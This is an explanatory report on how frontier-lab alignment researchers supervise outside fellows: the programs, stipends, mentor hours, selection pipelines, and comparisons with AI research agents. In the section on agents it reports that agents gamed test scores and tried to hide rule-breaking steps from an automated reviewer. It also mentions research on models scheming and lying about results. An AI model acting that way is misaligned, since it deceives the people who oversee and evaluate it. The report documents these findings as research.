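# How alignment researchers at frontier AI labs supervise outside fellows

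## The programs and the part lab researchers play in them

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model to misbehave on purpose and see whether an audit catches it, trace the internal steps behind an answer, or look for ways to supervise a model on tasks that people cannot easily check. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, have teams that do this research. Some team members also supervise people from outside the company who want to try safety research full-time for a few months, including software engineers changing careers, doctoral students, physicists and mathematicians.

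A fellow is an outside participant who does supervised research for a fixed term without joining the lab's research staff. MATS, the best-known program, long used the term "scholar" instead. The mentor is the experienced researcher who supervises the project. Mentors usually bring the research question or help narrow it, fellows do most of the hands-on work, and both hope to produce a paper. In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows had a "teacher" model with a liking for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, but only when the two models had the same base model.

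Labs have given several reasons for having their researchers supervise outside fellows. When Anthropic launched its fellowship in late 2024, it wrote that earlier collaborations had shown it could speed up work on its own safety priorities by supporting technical people in their first projects, whatever their previous experience. It added that the field needed more researchers and a wider range of perspectives. Hiring is also a motive. In an August 2025 advertisement, Anthropic told applicants that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire".

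These are recruiting texts, so a lab has little reason to mention failed projects or the hours they took. The stated motives are still plausible, but they sometimes conflict. A mentor who mainly wants an experiment done will favor the candidate with the strongest record, while one who wants to enlarge the field has more reason to take someone who would otherwise never enter it.

### Who selects, pays, employs and supervises

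A lab researcher can take on fellows through an independent program, the lab's own fellowship, or a private arrangement. The mentor's scientific work is much the same in each, but the three differ in who does the rest of the work.

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is an independent nonprofit that runs its program in Berkeley and London. It organizes fellows into streams, each led by one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants apply first to a broad track, such as empirical research or policy, and then to particular streams, which MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. The program and its mentors therefore share the selection. MATS pays the stipend, provides housing and meals, and can arrange a J-1 visa, the US visa for exchange visitors. The mentor's lab does not employ the fellow. MATS describes itself as a scientific and educational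 seminar and an independent research program.

MATS also supplies a second kind of supervisor, the research manager, a program employee who follows a project's progress, helps the fellow past obstacles and coordinates between the people involved. Research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week. The mentor stays in charge of the science, but the research manager can also notice when a project has stalled.

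Labs can be closely involved in independent programs. MATS's largest shared arrangement, which it calls the megastream, is a coalition of mentors who use a single application and often supervise projects together. Anthropic runs the megastream's opening session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations present projects. Lab employees who mentor in the megastream work largely among close colleagues, even though another organization runs the program.

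The Astra Fellowship works in a similar way. It is hosted by Constellation, a research center in Berkeley where many AI safety organizations and researchers have desks. Constellation pays the stipend and gives each fellow a weekly meeting with a senior expert and another with a research manager. The listing *Astra Fellowship*, for the January 2026 cohort, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the mentors' organizations. But many Astra mentors have no connection with a lab. For the strategy and governance stream that began in September 2026, Constellation advertised more than 25 mentors from organizations such as the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

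Other organizations do some of the work of running a lab's own fellowship. Anthropic provides the money, mentors and research priorities for its Fellows Program. According to its advertisement for the cohorts from July 2026 onward, Constellation manages the applications and interviews and runs the workspace in Berkeley. Anthropic stated in the launch announcement that fellows are not its employees. Its August 2025 advertisement named a "third-party talent partner" as the employer and listed medical insurance and a retirement plan for fellows in the United States.

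A program's legal form affects who can join it. Anthropic cannot sponsor visas for its fellows, who must live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the program and have permission to work there. An engineer from Brazil without that permission could come to Berkeley through MATS on a J-1 visa, and perhaps work there with an Anthropic mentor, but could not join Anthropic's fellowship.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is newer and lighter. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised fellows mentors from its staff, a monthly stipend and, for those not working remotely, a desk at Constellation, but no access to internal systems. OpenAI said it would review the applications and gave a Constellation address for questions. The announcement does not name a legal employer and leaves the details of pay and benefits to the application form.

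Lab researchers supervised outsiders privately before the labs had fellowships, and these arrangements need no program. The researcher chooses an outsider and they agree on a project. The outsider usually lives on income from a university post, a grant or another job. Anthropic reported about a dozen completed projects with external collaborators in the year before it launched its fellowship, many of them published at leading conferences. It also noted in that period that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. It did not say how many of the dozen projects were private and how many were supported by a program such as MATS, so the figure is a poor measure of informal mentoring. A private arrangement does not have to follow an application calendar, but the mentor has no research manager, and someone has to find the computing budget.

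In practice the arrangements overlap. Constellation hosts Astra, recruits for Anthropic and houses OpenAI's fellows, and MATS lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team among the groups its fellows join. A fellow's contract may therefore be a better guide to who handles the payroll than to whose research the fellow is doing.

### How the programs grew

MATS began in late 2021, three years before any of these labs had a fellowship of this type. By August 2026, it counted more than 630 researchers who had gone through its programs. Its summer cohort that year was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then held its first autumn cohort, from September 28 to December 4, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The change gives lab researchers more chances each year to take a fellow. The autumn cohort lasted ten weeks, while the winter 2027 cohort will last about twelve.

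Collaboration often continues after the main program ends. MATS offers an extension of six to twelve months, with funding for research and continued mentoring, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied. A mentor who agrees to ten or twelve weeks may therefore still be advising the same fellow a year later.

Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, mainly mid-career technical professionals, with matching and onboarding in March 2025. The August 2025 advertisement offered about two months, with a possible four-month extension if the collaboration went well. By spring 2026, the term was four months, again with a possible extension, and Anthropic was running several cohorts a year. The weekly stipend rose from $2,100 in the August 2025 advertisement to $3,850 in the spring 2026 one. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

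Some of Anthropic's fellows now work on subjects other than alignment. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for the January 2027 intake in AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. MATS also introduced tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations for its autumn cohort. Totals for either program therefore overstate the number of people doing alignment research under a lab mentor. The MATS total overstates it more, because many MATS mentors work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

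OpenAI followed with a pilot fellowship in April 2026. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) gives its length as six months, but the dates OpenAI published, September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, span a little under five. The first cohort is still at work, so nobody can yet judge the program by its results.

The newest programs look for people who are already senior. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic opened a Residency for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior grade in software companies). Applications closed on November 22. Residents need no background in machine learning. Each gets an Anthropic mentor, regular one-to-one guidance and time set aside for study. Anthropic justified the program by arguing that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and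 that senior people in other sciences often already have these skills. This supervision is unusual because the mentor may know far more about language models than the resident but far less about running a research group.

MATS opened a Residency in August 2026 for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, who stay for 6 to 24 months and set their own agendas. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, reports salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 a year and advisors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Advising a resident is a looser role for lab staff than mentoring a fellow on a project the mentor has proposed.

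Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship recruits beyond the usual candidates, bringing in philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy scholars for four months from January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they will build tests and training environments for questions in their fields that have no single checkable answer. They will use internal evaluation tools, which most outside fellows do not get. Their legal employer will be an employer of record, a firm that employs people on another company's behalf. Much of the work is making Claude, Anthropic's model, better at reasoning in these disciplines. The program is a supervised fellowship, but only part of it is alignment research in the sense used above.

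### The programs in late 2026

The table gives the most recent published terms. The stipend for Anthropic's fellows is the one advertised for cohorts from July 2026 onward.

| Program | Length | Place | Stipend or pay | Cohort size | Intended participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks; possible extension of 6–12 months | Berkeley or London | $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, $6,400 in winter 2027; housing, meals and travel on top | 120 in summer 2026 | People of any background with research potential |
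| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months | Berkeley, with a second hub in London | $8,400 a month | Not stated | People moving into full-time safety work |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months; possible extension | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week (£2,310 in the UK) | Not stated; over 200 in total since early 2025 | Technical people fluent in Python; no PhD needed |
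| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Berkeley or remote | Monthly stipend, amount not stated | Not stated | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | San Francisco preferred; remote possible | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Not stated | Professors, technical founders, staff-level engineers |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | 4 months | San Francisco; remote within the US in some cases | $100,000–$167,000 in total | Not stated | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law |

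Pay differs widely between the programs, even after allowing for benefits. Anthropic's weekly stipend is equivalent to about $16,700 a month, roughly two and a half times the cash that MATS will pay in the winter of 2027, although MATS fellows also get housing, meals and travel. Over a full year, the Anthropic stipend would come to about $200,000. A resident earns between 1.75 and 2.5 times that, or £265,000 to £375,000 a year in Britain, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a copy of the advertisement. The lab is presumably paying this much for the chance to bring an established scientist into the field.

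The cohort size column is the weakest because only MATS gives a figure for a recent cohort. That cohort had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, but some mentors supervise several fellows and others share a project, so the ratio doesn't show how many fellows each mentor supervised.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to run an alignment fellowship comparable to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, though this is hard to establish for certain because Google takes student researchers across many subjects and some of them may well work on safety. DeepMind does fund outside research through grants, which differ from fellowships in that it does not take on fellows to supervise. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals, with Schmidt Sciences and other funders, worth up to $10 million for researchers worldwide.

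Google DeepMind's researchers mentor mainly through other organizations' programs. In *Google DeepMind*, MATS describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, a member of the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team who studies whether models scheme against their overseers. The stream's projects included investigating why AI agents lie about their results and testing how different kinds of reinforcement learning affect the legibility of a model's written reasoning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, at least four times as many as Anthropic planned to admit to its first cohort.

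## Deciding how many fellows to take and how much time to set aside

Mentoring takes more time than the weekly meetings. Before a program starts, the mentor reads applications, marks the research tasks that applicants submit and perhaps interviews a few people. During the program, the mentor answers written questions, looks at results and comments on drafts. Afterward, the mentor may help revise the paper and will probably write references for fellows who apply for jobs.

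References take little time to write but matter a lot to employers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, gave employers better evidence than credentials, interviews or publications. Some organizations wanted mentors to complete a structured evaluation of every fellow. A mentor who has barely seen a fellow's work can't write a useful evaluation, which is a reason to take only as many fellows as one can follow closely.

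The work also starts long before the fellows arrive. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave December 23, 2025 as the application deadline for Nanda's stream. About 32 candidates would join a five-week online phase from February 2 to March 6, and about 8 of them would go on to a 12-week research phase from June 1 to August 21. Twelve weeks of supervision therefore took up parts of eight months. Nanda also had two cohorts at once during the online phase, because his previous cohort's research phase was scheduled for January 5 to March 27.

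### Advertised and reported hours

MATS has promised fellows about the same amount of mentor time for years. For summer 2024, MATS's *Program Overview* listed about one to two hours a week, with more frequent contact on Slack. MATS (2025) promised at least one hour a week for the following summer but warned applicants that mentors' availability varied considerably. For autumn 2026, MATS again told fellows to expect at least an hour a week.

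The best evidence on how much time fellows received comes from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, in which Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked fellows how long their mentor spent communicating with them each week. The median was 2.0 hours, but the mean was 3.0 because some fellows got far more time than the typical one. Someone planning for several fellows should budget closer to three hours each, since one or two of them may well need much more than the median.

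These figures describe MATS mentors in general, many of whom did not work at a frontier lab. The cohort's mentors included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Nanda, a team from New York University, and researchers at nonprofits. The New York team promised each project a one-hour weekly meeting, detailed comments on drafts, and Slack replies usually within 48 hours. A lab researcher might offer less because of a product deadline, or more because the fellow's project is close to the lab's own work.

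The survey could also understate or overstate the mentor's workload. Fellows can't see the time a mentor spends alone with a draft, so their answers probably leave some of it out. But four fellows who attend the same one-hour meeting may each report an hour, although the mentor spent only one.

Lab mentors have described their more recent arrangements mainly by the meetings they hold. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind told summer 2026 applicants on the MATS program page that he meets fellows as a group for one hour a week, fairly often schedules extra meetings, and helps with research obstacles in between. For the cohort that began in January 2026, Nanda offered each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week and some help on Slack. With eight fellows in four pairs, that makes six scheduled hours a week, or 45 minutes per fellow. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic ran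 a joint stream early in 2026 in which each project had just under an hour a week for presenting results and planning the next experiments.

Scheduled time in these streams is thus close to the one-hour minimum, and sometimes below it if a shared meeting's length is divided among the fellows attending. Informal help could easily take more time than the scheduled meetings. *Neel Nanda*, MATS's profile of Nanda's stream, includes the joke that he has spent "far too much time having MATS scholars", which six hours of meetings a week would hardly explain. But Nanda also runs the online phase for about 32 people, and in an earlier cohort he helped eight to ten of those who didn't advance beyond it write papers.

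### What the hours displace

Mentoring takes time that mentors would otherwise spend on their own research. In the 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said that spending time on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. When asked how they would have spent the winter without MATS, 74% of respondents said they would have put more time into the projects they were already pursuing outside the program. The other 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they otherwise had no time for.

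The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. With either count, one mentor's answer moves these percentages by at least four points. The percentages are still good evidence that mentors had little spare time, but they do not show how much research was lost, because a mentor who gave up one hour a month would give the same answer as one who gave up ten hours a week. Some mentors also said they would have mentored for another program that winter, so turning MATS down would not have freed those hours for research.

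Fellows at a lab usually can't take over the work their mentor puts aside to supervise them. Anthropic, for example, tells applicants that they will mainly use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public interfaces. If a mentor spends an afternoon supervising instead of debugging an audit of an unreleased model, the fellow may produce a good paper on a similar question, but the audit is still an afternoon late. When deciding how much time to set aside, mentors with urgent internal work should therefore count each hour as worth more than their average hour.

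Taking on another fellow also leaves less supervision for the fellows already there. Several people MATS interviewed in 2025 worked at organizations that had money to hire juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. MATS concluded that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality declines. It didn't say how many, and the limit presumably depends on how independent the fellows are.

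### Mentoring's place in the lab job

The labs organize so much of this mentoring that they must regard some of it as work. Anthropic offers "direct mentorship" from its researchers as a benefit of its fellowship and lists senior staff such as Jan Leike among the possible mentors. The megastream was renamed the "Anthropic Stream" in MATS's autumn 2026 program. Anthropic also holds sessions in which its researchers pitch projects to its own fellows. With so many fellows, the company could hardly have relied on employees to do all the mentoring in their spare time.

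Individual researchers still seem to decide whether to take part. In the Anthropic Stream, whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, so a researcher who pitches nothing presumably supervises no one, except perhaps as a co-mentor. In 2023-24, MATS asked prospective mentors to submit an expression of interest and state the maximum number of fellows they would accept. It also considered how each person would otherwise spend the time.

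Temperament also seems to matter. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Nanda said that he finds managing and supervising people "really fun" but that many researchers do it "very grudgingly". He was talking about management in general, so this is weak evidence of how lab staff feel about supervising fellows. Nanda, who was then leading a team of about eight at Google DeepMind, thought he could have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. He referred outsiders who asked him for mentoring to MATS. Wiblin, the interviewer, also reports Nanda's view that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, partly because they are too busy, and that the same applies in industry.

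None of the three labs appears to have published how many hours a mentor may spend on fellows, or whether mentoring counts toward promotion. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much time its first fellows would get with their mentors. A researcher who wants to take fellows should therefore ask their manager which other work can wait. If none of it can, the researcher will have to mentor on evenings and weekends, or give the fellows less time than they expected.

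### A time budget for four fellows

Suppose a lab researcher takes four fellows for 12 weeks and spends 2 to 3 hours a week on each, following the median and mean in the 2023-24 survey. The researcher would spend 8 to 12 hours a week on supervision, or 20 to 30% of a 40-hour week, and 96 to 144 hours over the whole program. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a commitment of 40 hours a week for the 12-week winter 2027 program, so the four fellows together would work 1,920 hours.

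Supervising fellows breaks even when an average hour of a fellow's work produces as much useful research as the mentor would have produced in 3 to 4.5 minutes. This is 5% to 7.5% of an hour, found by dividing the mentor's hours by the fellows' hours (96 ÷ 1,920 at the lower end and 144 ÷ 1,920 at the upper end).

Assuming it takes 10 hours to choose each fellow, selection adds 40 hours to the mentor's time, bringing the total to 136 to 184 hours and the break-even value to about 7 to 10%. Ten hours may be too low for a popular mentor. In 2023-24, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. At 2.6%, there are about 38 applications for each place, so 10 hours leaves less than 16 minutes for each application, including any interviews. At 33%, there are only three applications for each place, so 10 hours is generous.

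The same calculation works for other programs. If each fellow takes *h* mentor-hours a week and *s* hours of selection, and the program lasts *w* weeks, the break-even value is (*hw* + *s*) ÷ 40*w*. Selection time raises this value more in a shorter program. For MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, which lasts ten weeks, the value is 7.5 to 10% under the same assumptions.

Shared meetings can save a supervisor a lot of time. The table still assumes four fellows, 12 weeks and 10 hours of selection per fellow. Its last three rows use Nanda's format of an hour and a half for each pair of fellows.

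| Arrangement | Mentor-hours a week | Mentor-hours over 12 weeks | Total with selection | Break-even value without selection | Break-even value with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours for each fellow separately | 8 | 96 | 136 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 hours for each fellow separately | 12 | 144 | 184 | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Two pairs, meetings only | 3 | 36 | 76 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Two pairs, plus 1 hour of written help per fellow | 7 | 84 | 124 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
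| Two pairs, two mentors at every meeting | 6 | 72 | 112 | 3.8% | 5.8% |

Supervising fellows in pairs means fewer meetings, but it saves less time than that implies because selecting fellows and giving written help take as long as before. If a co-mentor attends every meeting, that uses up much of the time saved, although a second opinion may be worth it. Four fellows in pairs also work on only two projects, when separately they might have worked on four. Whether the mentor loses anything depends on whether a pair gets further than one person would.

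A target of up to 10% is harder to meet than it looks, because it is an average over all the fellow-hours, including the weeks spent learning the tools and the projects that fail. If two of the four fellows produce nothing useful, the other two must reach 14 to 19%. The calculation also treats all the mentor's hours as equal. Four meetings scattered across a week may break up the long stretches that difficult research needs, and the table doesn't include the hours lost that way.

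A mentor can spend as much time on a fellow after the program as during it. At two hours a week, the main program takes 24 hours of the mentor's time, and a six-month extension at one hour a week takes another 26. The fellow keeps producing research during the extension, so it isn't necessarily a worse use of the mentor's time, but the mentor should have room for it.

Other omissions make mentoring look less worthwhile for the mentor than it is. The calculation leaves out the work that research managers take over, what mentors learn, and the fellows whom the lab later hires. For the field as a whole, however, it overstates the mentor's contribution, because part of the fellows' work would have happened anyway. Without MATS, 24% of the 2023-24 fellows might have done alignment research on their own, and 13% might have done it with another mentor.

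A mentor can't use the break-even value to decide how many fellows to take, because the number of fellows cancels out of the formula. The weekly total is more useful. At three hours per fellow each week, two fellows take 15% of a 40-hour week, four take 30% and eight take 60%. Few lab researchers could give up 60% of their week, so a mentor who wants more than about four fellows will probably have to hold shared meetings, as Nanda does with his eight.

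Four is already a little above the average of about three fellows per mentor in 2023-24. When MATS allocated its limited places that winter, it estimated the value of adding one more fellow under each mentor. It might give an experienced mentor four fellows before giving a newer one any, but it thought a new mentor's first fellow could be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth. Someone who has never supervised can sensibly start with one fellow or a single pair, which takes 2 to 3 hours a week and lets them learn how much unscheduled help people ask for.

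### Fellows and AI agents

A lab researcher can now spend the hours that supervising fellows would take directing AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. Two 2026 projects by Anthropic researchers and fellows compared such agents with people.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, for computing and model use.

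*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the comparison to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, testing training methods on small models. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods did better than the humans' ideas, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. However, the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, which is what fellows spend most of their months doing.

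Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 an hour per agent, against the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. At that rate, a team of five agents running for the full 48 hours costs $960, plus the computing for the training runs. A MATS fellow's stipend for winter 2027 works out to about $37 an hour, and the program will pay up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, or up to another $92 an hour. The mentor doesn't pay either bill, though, so how much attention the work needs matters more to them.

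Agents need most of that attention before and after they run. Someone has to choose a score that measures the right thing and then check how the agents raised it. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, but their agents still discovered, for instance, that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), including attempts to hide rule-breaking steps from the automated reviewer. A person could read that many runs but could easily miss them without a monitor to flag them.

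The results may also not carry over to the models a lab ships. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The later project got further. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on the ten failures.

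Mentors' ideas may help less than mentors expect. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human-written idea did not improve their results. But Wen and colleagues found that their agents learned faster and scored higher when each began with a different research direction. The two findings are compatible if the benefit came from variety, since agents left to themselves soon settled on a few approaches. In both projects, the harder task for the humans was deciding what to measure.

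A fellow's months are therefore poorly spent working by hand on a project with a trustworthy score, such as finding the training method that most reduces sycophancy on a set of benchmarks. Agents have improved since both experiments, which strengthens the point. Fellows are a better choice for questions that nobody yet knows how to score, or for building the tests that agents will then work on. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that every hour any researcher spends on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment more.

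Fellows can also direct agents. Chen, the first author of the study of ten failures, was an Anthropic fellow, and Wen and colleagues did part of their work in the same program. A mentor can therefore supervise one fellow who manages a team of agents, perhaps without spending more time than before.

The time budget changes if agents make the mentor's hours more productive. Suppose an hour spent directing agents yields three times as much as an hour of the mentor's unaided research. The break-even value of a fellow-hour then rises from 7–10% to 21–29%. A fellow who gains as much from agents as the mentor will meet the higher threshold as easily as the old one, but not every fellow will gain that much. In the 2025 interviews, organizations told MATS that senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively than juniors, who often accepted poor code without question. The organizations also expected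 to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. When a mentor can take only two or three fellows, a candidate's ability to notice when an agent's result is wrong may now matter more than the ability to produce the result unaided.

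## Selecting mentors and fellows

Lab researchers who want to mentor in MATS have to apply, much as fellows do. For the winter 2024-25 program, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, almost three times the number MATS expected to admit (about 80).

### How MATS allocates places to mentors

In 2023-24, MATS's executives reviewed prospective mentors themselves. A year later they relied mainly on 12 advisors from research nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. They included Nanda and Ethan Perez, who mentors at Anthropic. Advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, recommended a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and declared any conflict of interest. Most rated only people in their own area, and the median applicant had four ratings.

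MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly because it suspected its sample of advisors was biased. It then used the advisors' marks and recommendations to decide how many fellows to offer each mentor. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from fellows and research managers, so a mentor who neglects one cohort may get fewer places in the next. Some mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS offered, and MATS gave those places to other mentors or to people on its waiting list. It filled 77 places in total.

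Applicants' fields made a large difference to their chances of becoming mentors. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The interpretability applicants weren't necessarily weaker, since Rocket and colleagues had announced that MATS would reduce the field's dominance after it accounted for 52% of fellows' presentations in winter 2023-24.

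One reader of MATS's account objected that statistics about the advisors gave outsiders almost no basis for deciding whether to trust them. MATS had kept the names private so that advisors could criticize applicants without fearing reprisals, but it later named ten of the 12. The names matter because some advisors were also mentors and so had a stake in how MATS divided the places. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, but an advisor could still favor people with similar views about which research is worth doing, and a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal that. Competition has since grown, with 115 people applying to mentor in summer 2025.

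### From application to offer

Applications for the MATS winter 2027 program closed on September 6, 2026, and MATS scheduled offers for early to mid-November. In the first stage, MATS asked for two answers of about 200 to 600 words and set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants also named two referees, but MATS contacts referees for only some of the applicants who advance.

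In the second stage, applicants to the empirical track took one or two standardized tests of research judgment and technical skill. MATS told them to expect the coding assessment to take three to five hours. Those who passed then chose streams, ranked them and answered each stream's questions. Applicants to the other tracks went straight to choosing streams.

Mentors reviewed the applications only after this. They could interview applicants or set a work test (a timed or limited piece of research or programming) before ranking the ones they wanted. MATS then matched the mentors' rankings with the applicants' rankings and sent each successful applicant a single offer, so a mentor could lose a first choice to another stream.

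*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is an account by a fellow who joined the OpenAI stream in autumn 2026. The fellow had published in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience to put on a résumé, and scored a poor 435 out of 600 on the coding test. The fellow had about a week to answer 14 questions for nine streams, which took 20 to 25 hours. Eight streams rejected the fellow. The ninth, OpenAI's, held a 25-minute interview in which the fellow presented a paper received the day before and discussed research ideas. The fellow thought the written research proposal had earned the interview. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship had earlier rejected the fellow.

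*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes almost the reverse experience. yeedrag reported getting a perfect score on an older version of the coding test and receiving a work test from a mentor they had not applied to. MATS rejected yeedrag after they had put in 22 hours of work. Astra accepted yeedrag the same season, after a process that included a half-hour interview with a Google DeepMind researcher and a five-hour exercise in forming hypotheses, running experiments and preparing a presentation. Two applicants can't show how often programs disagree about the same person, but a mentor should not give much weight to another program's rejection.

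### Central screening and mentors' own tests

If the program screens applicants centrally, mentors read fewer applications and everyone faces the same standard. A mentor's own test takes more time but can measure whether someone suits a particular kind of project. MATS has moved from mentor-run tests toward central screening.

In winter 2023-24, mentors did most of the selecting. MATS had 429 applicants and accepted 15% of them for the research phase, though some mentors took a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3%. Mentors generally set their own demanding questions and tasks. At Perez's suggestion, MATS also bought programming tests from CodeSignal, a testing company, to save mentors work. But MATS could afford to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test.

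MATS defended such a strict process because it expected most of the program's impact to come from a small number of exceptional people. It preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one who would use up a mentor's time. Mentors didn't always select for the skills they later wanted. One turned down an applicant with a perfect programming score, then told MATS they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

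The system was still much the same for summer 2024. According to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one part of the application form listed 18 mentors, ten of whom had their own questions, some of which required answers of several hundred words. This was tolerable with a few hundred applicants, but by summer 2026 there were about 2,200.

The most detailed account of how MATS handled applications is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of application records dated May 10, 2026. Its pages are unsigned, and MATS does not appear to have published the figures under its own name. The writer refers to "our composite" and had access to mentors' private ratings, so the analysis very probably comes from inside MATS, but nobody has publicly vouched for it. This caution applies to every figure below from these pages.

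In the summer 2026 process, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Applicants who passed then received scores from a language model that followed written rubrics. For the empirical track, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

Total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was weighted 50% for machine-learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. The program multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist with an excellent research record could lose 40% of their research score this way. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it works against the career changers these programs say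 they want.

About 600 people scored high enough to advance and choose streams, and MATS made about 120 offers, equal to 5.5% of all applicants. This is within the 4 to 7% range that MATS gives in its advice to applicants.

Central screening also saved rejected applicants a lot of work. The OpenAI-stream fellow reported spending two hours on the first form, and yeedrag spent 15 more on the coding test and stream questions. If those times were typical, the 2,200 applicants spent 4,400 hours on the first stage and the 600 who advanced spent another 9,000, for a total of 13,400 hours, or about 112 for each offer. If all 2,200 had taken the test and written essays for mentors, the total would have been 37,400 hours.

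The central score agreed only moderately with mentors' preferences. The analysis measures agreement using AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 for all empirical applicants, but this overstates the agreement because mentors rarely got to consider applicants with low scores. Among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors, it was 0.68.

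Part of the reason is that interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skills, while streams on oversight and control favored software engineering and soft skills. A single formula has to compromise between them. MATS also advanced 14 people whose total scores were too low but whose coding scores were in the top 10%. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. The numbers are tiny, but a second way to advance for people with one outstanding skill looks worth keeping.

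Mentors can also combine application review with a work test. The megastream, run that summer by Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed all of the roughly 600 applicants who had passed central screening and gave the most promising a five-hour take-home test. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people finished the test and six of them received an offer. The other 81 spent about 405 hours on it in total, although at least one stream ranked more than a quarter of them.

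The central score had almost no correlation with results on that test (0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 applicants had already done well in the earlier stages, so their central scores varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Even so, the take-home test gave the lab researchers information that the central score had not. If a mentor's project depends on fast, careful engineering, asking for five hours of an applicant's time seems reasonable at this late stage, but it would be hard to justify asking this of every applicant.

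### Neel Nanda's staged selection

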